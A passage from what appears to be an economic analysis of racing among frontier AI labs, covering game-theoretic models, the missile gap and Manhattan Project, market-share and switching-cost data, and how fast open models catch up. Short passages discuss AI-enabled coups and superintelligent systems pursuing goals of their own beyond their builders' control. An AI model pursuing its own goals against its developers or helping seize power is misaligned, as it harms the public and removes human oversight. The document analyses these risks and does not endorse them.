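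Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap through an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three. The other routes took about 14.5 years. In that time a company could change owners, go bankrupt, or lose and regain the technical lead more than once. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which feedbacks to watch than for estimating the odds that one lab will dominate.

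### Turning capability into money or power

A lab with a temporary lead in capability still has to turn it into a lasting advantage. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A lab with a six-month lead could not build either in time, so it would have to buy or rent existing computers. If it could get 64 times as much work from each chip as its rival, it could afford to outbid the rival for them, but it could not force out a rival that owned its data centres or had a long contract.

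The lab would also have to choose between selling its best models and keeping them to itself. Selling them would earn money but show rivals what was possible, and rivals might train their own models on the answers of the lab's models, a practice known as distillation. Kokotajlo notes that a company that keeps its innovations to itself gives up income and may lose to competitors that sell theirs. He also lists ways for a leader to extend its lead, such as lobbying for rules that keep rivals out and attracting the best staff and more investment.

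Governments are another obstacle. Kokotajlo reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano found it plausible for a major country to gain a decisive advantage, but not for a company. A government can tax a lab, seize its computers or order it to share its technology. Kokotajlo answers that a company would not need to fight a government if the company could gain control of that government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

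*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (summarised in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*), argues that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. One reason is that coups have normally needed many people's cooperation, and leaders could remove that safeguard by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems. If so, political power could become part of what a lab gains by winning the race. But a lab's leaders would still need access to the armed forces or other institutions, which having the best model would not give them.

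Governments might also act too late. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower tried to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 12 percent of cases with it. A government has more power over a company on its own territory than over a foreign economy, and could order it to stop training. But it would have to notice the danger early enough and be willing to give up the benefits of a fast-growing national champion.

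Some people in the industry want governments to prepare for this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. The AI Futures Project went further, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A credible plan to slow every lab would reduce the value of getting ahead. But a lab that expected the rules to preserve its lead would have a reason to hurry before they took effect.

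Finally, a lab may not control what it builds. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argues that a handful of superintelligent systems could control everything, and that nobody yet knows how to specify their values. If the systems pursue goals of their own, the company that builds them first gains nothing from its lead.

This risk reduces the incentive to race, but it may not remove it. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of winning 10,000 added 100 to the prize spread. If the winner has only a one in ten chance of controlling its system, the addition falls to 10 and the spread to 20. Half of that is 10, which equals the cost of speed, so the companies no longer gain by racing. If they think their chance of control is one in two, half the spread is 30 and they still race. A lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' therefore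 has a stronger reason to hurry than one that doubts anyone could control such a system.

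## The view that companies race because they expect others to

Two companies may race even though both would rather not, because each expects the other to. On this view, whether frontier AI labs race depends mostly on what they believe about one another. A change in those beliefs could start or stop a race even if the market and the technology stayed the same.

Companies' expectations about each other can cause a race only under certain payoffs. In the earlier market of 100 with a 90/10 split, going fast was better whatever the rival did, so a company's expectations did not affect its choice.

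Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a company that rushes while its rival takes care now loses 40 to lawsuits and lost trust, so it gets 40 instead of 80. It has this loss because courts and customers can see from the rival's product that a safer one was possible. If both companies rush, there is no careful product to compare theirs with, and neither has this loss.

| What one company keeps | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
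|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, going slow | 50 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, going fast | 80 | 40 |
| Stag hunt, going slow | 50 | 10 |
| Stag hunt, going fast | 40 | 40 |

Game theorists call the second game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each company does best by matching its rival's pace, whether slow or fast. Either pace can last once both companies adopt it, because neither gains by changing pace alone.

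In the stag hunt, a company that goes fast gets 40 whatever its rival does. A company that goes slow gets 50 if its rival also goes slow and 10 if its rival goes fast, so going slow is the better choice only if the company is more than 75 percent sure its rival will do the same. At 80 percent, going slow is worth 42 on average, and at 70 percent it is worth 38. A rumour that lowers both companies' confidence from 80 to 70 percent is therefore enough to start a race. Each company then sees the other speeding up and concludes that its worry was justified.

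A company can end up racing even if it doesn't think its rival wants to race. It may know that the rival prefers a normal pace but suspect that the rival has heard a false report that the company plans to race. The rival would then speed up in self-defence, and the company would have to do the same. Both companies therefore need reassurance, and each has to know that the other has received it.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

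*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how the same rivals can be in either game. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

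Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, the gain is 20. The table shows the payoffs when the harm is 10 and when it is 30.

| What one country expects | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 10, baseline | 60 | 30 |
| Harm of 10, accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| Harm of 30, baseline | 60 | 10 |
| Harm of 30, accelerated | 50 | 30 |

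With a harm of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. With a harm of 30, each prefers to match the other's pace, as in the stag hunt. The game changes when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B).

These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. It has to be more than two thirds sure if the harm is 30, and more than half sure if the harm is 40. With a harm of 10, the formula gives 200 percent, so no amount of trust is enough.

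The countries act on the gains and harms they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief about the rival can lead to a race. Misjudging the prize or the danger can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Beliefs about timing matter too. In another version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries earn smaller returns while they wait. If a country earns C per round when both hold back and F when it accelerates alone, mutual restraint is stable when

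((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Suppose the harm is 10, which led to a prisoner's dilemma in the single-round game, and holding back earns 5 more per round because speed is expensive. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is about 1.1 and restraint can last, but if the chance is 50 percent, the left side is 10 and restraint can't last. Companies could therefore start racing simply because they come to believe that AGI is near.

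Fear of the rival is especially powerful in this model because Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that follows its rival therefore adds no danger. If the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the harm each suffers, the second country would do better not to follow. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the countries' strategies.

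They also assume that governments steer their companies' choices. A company deciding for itself would count only the harm to its own interests, which may be a small part of the total. That would make c smaller, so companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries were in a stag hunt.

### How talk could start a race

Concern about the language of racing predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work and argued that a race makes technical precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

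Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because of the actions it inspires. When one country invests more in AI to protect itself, its rival may see a threat and invest more too, which the first country takes as proof that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson say that the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures alarm the other.

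Companies could go through the same cycle. A lab that orders a large data centre in case demand grows may look to its rivals as if it is trying to pull ahead. If they order larger ones, the first lab has a reason to expand again. The labs can end up racing without any of them wanting to, but only if each mistakes the others' caution for ambition.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, for its finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment shows that the country is racing to AGI. They fear that an American race to AGI could lead China to start racing too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI. Zhipu, a Chinese lab that does aim for AGI, had raised about $2 billion,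 while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This evidence concerns countries and does not show that the race between companies is also fictional. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that the contest between America and China is largely fictional but that a race to AGI does exist, mostly between US-based companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that anyone was yet racing to AGI, partly because researchers still moved between leading labs and many frontier models were open-weight, which meant anyone could download and run them. Researchers' movement is weak evidence that companies aren't racing, because a company in a hurry has good reason to hire its rivals' staff. Open-weight releases are better evidence, because a lab that publishes its best model gives away some of its lead. But a lab that is behind may publish its model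 to weaken the leader.

Talk of a race can also be useful to people who don't believe in one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use national-security language to resist regulation. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

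Such talk is poor evidence of what a company expects, but it can still help cause a race. In 2024, a campaign funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. When the law requires every lab to run a test, no lab can gain speed by skipping it. Defeating such a law leaves labs free to skip the test, whether or not the warning about China was sincere.

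### The missile gap and the Manhattan Project

The "missile gap" is a case of a mistaken belief feeding an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers.

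The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that time, said in 1967 that America would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the fear had helped create the gap that Americans had once imagined.

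However, correcting the mistake in 1961 did not stop the build-up. McNamara blamed uncertainty about what the Soviet Union might build later, and air force commanders wanted more missiles than they got. This weakens the idea that better information about a rival is enough to end a race.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, raises the same difficulty. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war. In late 1944, Allied investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that December, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that its scientists had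 never worked harder to finish quickly than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

By then they were no longer racing Germany in the sense used here, because the absence of a German bomb did not slow them down. The expectation of a rival had helped to start the project, but the work continued without one because America was still at war with Japan and the project already had momentum.

A lab could reach the same point after ordering data centres during a scare. In the stag hunt above, speed costs 10. Before the scare, a company with a slow rival would have earned 10 more by going slow than by going fast. Once it has spent the money, it ends up with 40 either way, so reassurance that its rival will go slow gives it no reason to slow down.

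### Do beliefs simply follow payoffs?

Critics of this view can reply that labs expect each other to race because racing benefits each of them, so a change of language would achieve little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model with this result for rival economies. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1, both economies start with a capability of 10, and pausing lowers an economy's capability by 2. An economy that pauses alone sees its security fall from 0 to −2. If its rival has already paused, pausing too lowers its security from 2 to 0. Pausing lowers security by 2 in both cases, so whether an economy trusts its rival to pause doesn't affect its decision.

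Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly support this reply. They say the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as competition between industry labs for a small pool of talented researchers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also treats the contest as real. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits hold them back.

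The reply is correct in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the payoffs allow both outcomes, so payoffs alone can't explain why companies expect one rather than the other. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which game the labs are in.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the AI race is a stag hunt. They start from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and leave the payoff for restraint against a racer at 0. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating, because a technology that could give one state a decisive military advantage could also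 provoke a war or escape control.

Both arguments are about powerful countries and are weaker for companies. A lab would not suffer most of the damage from a war, and competition law may limit what it can gain by cooperating with its rivals. A commercial stag hunt needs some penalty for rushing alone, such as the lawsuits in the example.

Investors' beliefs complicate the reply further because they affect a company's payoffs. In the 55/45 market, neither company hurries. But if investors come to believe that the winner will take everything, they may give the leader an extra 40 in funding. The prize spread then rises from 10 to 50, and half of it is now 25, well above the cost of 10. Both companies then have a reason to race, even though customers' behavior hasn't changed.

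### Evidence that would separate beliefs from payoffs

The most direct evidence for this view would be labs slowing down once they could verify that their rivals had, even with no penalty for continuing to race. That would suggest a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would take advantage of its rivals' restraint. A promise to slow down would be a poor test on its own, because labs in a stag hunt would also keep racing if they did not believe it.

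False alarms would also be useful evidence. If a lab shortened its testing after hearing a false rumour that a rival was about to release a model, its expectations must have driven the decision. Internal forecasts of rivals' release dates would show whether labs systematically overestimate each other, as the scientists studying proteins overestimated their chance of losing a race. They would be more informative than speeches meant for investors or politicians.

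Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move, which is some indirect evidence for this view. The immediate reward can't explain the copying, because it was 1.4 higher for an unsafe move than for a safe one whatever the opponent did.

They also modelled players who copy their opponent's last move. Two such players stay safe throughout if both start safely and unsafe throughout if both start unsafely, so the same rule and payoffs may or may not produce a race.

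However, the real players may have been retaliating or trying to teach their opponents to play safely, and the study cannot establish that one player's move caused the next. Unsafe play also had a higher payoff in every round, so the experiment does not show how people would behave in a stag hunt. A better test would give players stag-hunt payoffs and vary only what they were told about their opponents.

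## Do customers stay with the leading model?

If frontier AI is in ordinary competition, customers should leave a lab soon after a rival overtakes it. If the market is tipping, most should stay even when a better or cheaper model is available.

| | Ordinary competition | Tipping |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Changes hands often | Stays with one company for years |
| Prices | Rivals force them down | The leader can charge more than its rivals |
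| Suppliers | Many customers use several | Most customers use one |
| When a rival releases a better model | Customers move | Customers stay |

Customers may stay with one lab because they prefer its model for their kind of work, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, so loyalty alone would not prove that the market is tipping.

### Turnover and prices on OpenRouter

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies which AI models businesses buy. Most of its data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account and one request format. It also uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service that show which models each firm used between July 2023 and June 2025.

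In 2025, the most-used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. None of the ten leading models in December had existed in February. Those ten had about 30 percent of all use in September and about 60 percent in December. The leading company also changed. Anthropic reached 50 percent of use early in the year, Google overtook it with just over 40 percent, and xAI led for a time after releasing a cheap coding model in August.

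This turnover suggests that the market has not already tipped toward one company. But a few companies had most of the business at any one time. The largest had 25 to 50 percent and the second had 15 to 30 percent. Business was much more concentrated in some kinds of work. In translation, it was about as concentrated as in a market that two companies split 88 to 12.

Prices also fell as the ordinary-competition view predicts. Within two years, the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of GPT-4's original price. Customers used the savings to move to better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed. A later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, uses only the OpenRouter data and again reports rapid turnover and a thousandfold fall in price.

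Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet Demirer and colleagues put their share of use at under 30 percent. Their chart, however, shows that share rising to 45 percent in August 2025 before falling to 25 percent in December. If customers cared only about price and test scores, closed models would have lost nearly all their business. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss real differences in quality, or that customers worry about privacy and support.

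Most customers don't buy the best model. The best model scored over 0.7 on one index in December 2025, but nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used the most capable models, while translators used some of the least capable. The best models have a larger share of spending than of use. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in data from the payments company Ramp. A lab that falls behind can still find plenty of work for its model, but much of that work brings in little money.

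Demirer and colleagues also estimated price elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent. They got 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens and brings in about 1 percent more revenue. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, the cheapest would get almost all the sales. The estimate is weak evidence about how customers would respond to a lasting price cut by a lab, because it covers only short-run changes and OpenRouter's software picks the host for some customers.

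### What happens when a better model arrives

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, followed three releases on OpenRouter. Developers adopted each new model quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its customers came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, took no visible business from its rivals and seems to have attracted new uses.

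Google's next release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a better test of loyalty. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 72.9 percent on a coding test on which Claude scored 60.4 percent without its reasoning mode. Its use rose fast but stayed below Claude's, perhaps partly because Google at first limited how much developers could use it. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may be better in ways the test didn't measure, that its brand may matter, or that coding tools may work better with it. Customers would be less free to leave for an improved rival if their tools depended on Claude than if Claude was simply better.

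Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), estimated how customers move between models when prices change. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's most capable models, and followed them for 27 weeks. When one product's price rises by 10 percent, use of another product of the same kind (open or closed) rises by about 1.3 percent on average, while use of a product of the other kind rises by less than 0.1 percent. Closed labs therefore seem to compete mainly with each other, with little pressure from cheap open models in the short run.

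Lisk's estimate of how much a product's sales fall when its price rises is less secure because it depends on OpenRouter's share of the relevant market. Lisk assumed a share of one half, which gives a fall of 0.78 percent for each one percent rise in price. A share of two thirds would give a fall of 1.10 percent. The contrast between open and closed models hardly depends on this assumption.

OpenRouter customers probably switch models more easily than others. They can change models without rewriting their requests, and many are start-ups with few old systems to maintain. They also pay OpenRouter a fee of about 5 percent, which makes most sense for customers who value being able to switch. If these customers stay with Claude when a cheaper model scores higher on a test, a bank that has built its software around one lab's models would probably be slower to leave.

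The firms in the Azure data are more established. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most firms with several models gave over 90 percent of their use to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the firms were only experimenting with the others. This concentration is only limited support for the tipping view, because nearly all the popular models on Azure were then OpenAI's, which makes the data better evidence about loyalty to a model than about loyalty to a company. A firm that replaced one OpenAI model with another counts as using two, while a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon might count as using one.

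### Business customers in 2026

OpenAI has lost the lead it had among businesses in 2023. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, has published estimates of the labs' market shares for several years, most recently in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Willison (2024) quotes some of the earlier estimates, and others are in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

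| Share of the business market | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% |

Google's share fell from 21 to 9 percent in the year to 2026. The remaining developers, including all the Chinese ones, had 5 percent between them. Open-weight models, the main product of Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, had 19 percent of use but only 4 percent of spending.

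The change of leader favours the ordinary-competition view, but the two largest labs' share of spending also rose from 67 percent in 2025 to 86 percent in 2026, which fits the tipping view.

A survey by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, puts OpenAI first instead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that OpenAI has about 56 percent of large companies' spending. That survey is older and covers only 100 executives. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that the firm has invested in OpenAI, so both firms' surveys show one of their own investments in the lead.

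The labs' revenues suggest that Anthropic was ahead by late 2026. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), while OpenAI took in $10 billion, including its sales to consumers (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*).

Ramp's records of payments by American businesses show a closer contest. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). By October, 44.8 percent of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that Ramp counts any payment, so a firm with one subscription has the same weight as one spending millions.

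Many of these businesses pay both leading labs. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, but the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI.

### Few customers leave, but new spending moves

Only 11 percent of the teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share had fallen from 34 to 25 percent since the previous autumn. OpenAI could lose its lead without losing many customers because the market was growing so fast and most of the new money went to other suppliers. Total spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over about six months, so OpenAI's part of it would have grown from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

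Loyal customers can make a race more likely in a growing market. Suppose two companies each have half of a market of 100, and the market doubles. All the old customers stay, but the new spending splits 90/10 in favour of the company with the better model that year. One company ends up with 140 and the other with 60. The prize spread is 80, the same as in the original 90/10 market, so speed is again worth its cost of 10. If the market had stopped growing, both companies would have stayed at 50 and neither would have had a reason to race.

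Growth has slowed since the summer of 2026. Kharazian reports that business spending on AI rose only 1.65 percent in October, while the average price of a token fell 21 percent in a month. If growth stays this slow, labs will have to win customers from each other to gain much revenue, which will make it easier to see how loyal those customers are.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality by the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that quarter, but revenue still rose 45 percent. This is consistent with existing customers staying while some new spending went elsewhere. But three months is too short to tell, since many customers would need that long to switch.

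Anthropic's net revenue retention doesn't show whether customers stay, either. Sacra, a research firm, puts it at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. The figure would be the same if a tenth of them had left and the rest spent ten times as much.

A small number of buyers could also change the ranking quickly. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Companies that size can afford engineers to keep a second supplier ready.

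### What makes switching hard

Businesses do replace models, but the work takes time. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced a model in a working system. Of these, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent found it almost effortless. The survey counted changes of model, so some of these companies may have switched to another model from the same lab.

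Executives tend to underestimate the work of changing AI supplier. 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026) reports a survey of 500 executives in the United States by Zapier, which sells automation software. Of those executives, 89 percent expected to be able to change supplier within a month, but only 42 percent of the companies that tried said the move went smoothly. Companies had built up libraries of instructions written for one model, software that used one lab's tools, and staff habits.

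AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could make leaving harder still, because a company has to give them access to its files and systems and learn how far to trust them. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic needs to become so deeply embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible, which implies that it isn't yet. Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use of AI still falls sharply at weekends, so few companies seem to have agents working around the clock.

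Many companies send their requests through a gateway, software that can make switching easier by redirecting requests to another lab's model. Vonk (2026) argues in *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch* that a gateway reduces switching to changing a setting. Vonk also cites reports that the payments company Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a gateway provider, for more than $7 billion. But Marshall found that swaps took weeks even though gateways were common. A company with a gateway still has to check that the new model does the job.

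Open connection standards also reduce the work of switching labs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a company connect a database once and use it with different labs' models. For instance, the website that carries FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) offers an MCP connector for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data. A company with such a connector can change labs without rebuilding the link to its data, but it still has to rewrite and test its agents' instructions.

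Companies also protect themselves by using several suppliers. The opinion piece *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of large companies using three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 percent. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the typical large company also uses three platforms for managing agents, partly to avoid depending on one supplier.

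### Consumers, memory and bundling

ChatGPT's share of the consumer market fell below half in 2026. At the end of May it was 46.4 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). DeepSeek and the other assistants each had less than 5 percent. ChatGPT still had over 1.1 billion monthly users, while Gemini had 662 million.

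ChatGPT looks much more dominant in Graphite's estimate, with over 81 percent of all sessions on six chatbots' websites and apps in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The two firms use different methods and measures, but one explanation for the gap is that many people have tried Gemini and still do most of their chatting with ChatGPT. These people would resemble the firms on Azure that tested several models and relied on one.

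Customers may stay partly because their current assistant remembers their projects and preferences, which makes it more useful than a new one. They can transfer some of this memory by asking the old assistant to write out what it remembers and giving the result to the new one, or more easily with an import tool. Both methods work well for simple facts such as a job or a diet, but probably less well for years of conversations and files.

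Google can also reach people through products they already use. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) says people usually choose Gemini because it works well with Google's other services, and Google's Android phones also help it reach them. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?* attributes Gemini's growth among businesses to Google's existing accounts. Microsoft likewise leads in AI applications for large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey. But Google's share of direct spending on models fell by more than half in Menlo's figures despite bundling. Bundling seems to help most with people who want a convenient assistant, and least with developers who choose a model for their own software.

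### A test of loyalty

The clearest test would be whether customers leave a lab that has fallen behind on capability for a full year, which is long enough for them to finish their contracts and do the weeks of engineering that a move requires. If most of them left, the ordinary-competition view would be right about loyalty, but the tipping view would gain strong support if most stayed and kept paying higher prices.

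Even if customers stayed with a lab that had fallen behind, one would need to know why. Comparing old customers with similar new ones would help, because new customers have no switching costs. Suppose the lab kept 60 percent of its old customers' spending but won only 20 percent of new customers' spending. The gap of 40 points would be a rough measure of switching costs. If it won 60 percent from both groups, customers would like its model better than the tests suggest, and a rival could win them over by building one they liked more.

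## Do technical leads shrink or grow?

Customers' loyalty to a lab that has fallen behind matters less if labs catch up quickly. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to its rivals through publication, copying, hiring or theft, shortens technical leads. Automated AI research may lengthen them, because the lab with the best model can use it to help develop the next one.

### How far behind the followers are

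Most measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which usually come from followers. A common method is to take an open model's test score and count the months since a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests into one score and found that open models were on average four months behind in the first five months of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June.

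The lag is longer for some abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October, and gives a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

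There is little sign that the overall lag is shrinking or growing. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months and 7 index points to four months and 8 points in 2026, but Tech Jack Solutions gives the newer figure an uncertainty range of 7 to 11 points, so the difference could be noise. *Prediction*, an analysis of 18 measures by the company Doubleword, found an average lag of just under five months with almost no trend. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures rose moderately. Coding matters more than most abilities for competition between labs, because programmers tend to buy the most capable models.

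A model can trail the frontier by only a few months and still be much less capable. Since late 2024 the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to cross, not four. The figures probably differ because models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass an open model's score may pass it by a wide margin, and the lag in months doesn't measure that margin. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

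Leads among the closed labs have also been short. OpenAI's o1 held the record on Epoch's index from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it less than four months later. OpenAI's o3 took the record back after 16 days. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini and o3 overlap, so it isn't certain which was better.

### How o1's method spread

DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first versions of OpenAI's o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version, which came out in early December 2024. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then published both the method and the model, so other labs could copy them.

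Reasoning models also appear to have sped up progress in general. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and on its index reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Yet *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so faster progress doesn't always widen leads. But DeepSeek only needed to learn a training method. It would be harder to copy an advantage that came from thousands of unreleased AI systems doing research inside a rival lab.

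Matching a model's test scores is also easier than matching its usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In usefulness, then, followers came closer to the leaders in 2026 than they had with R1.

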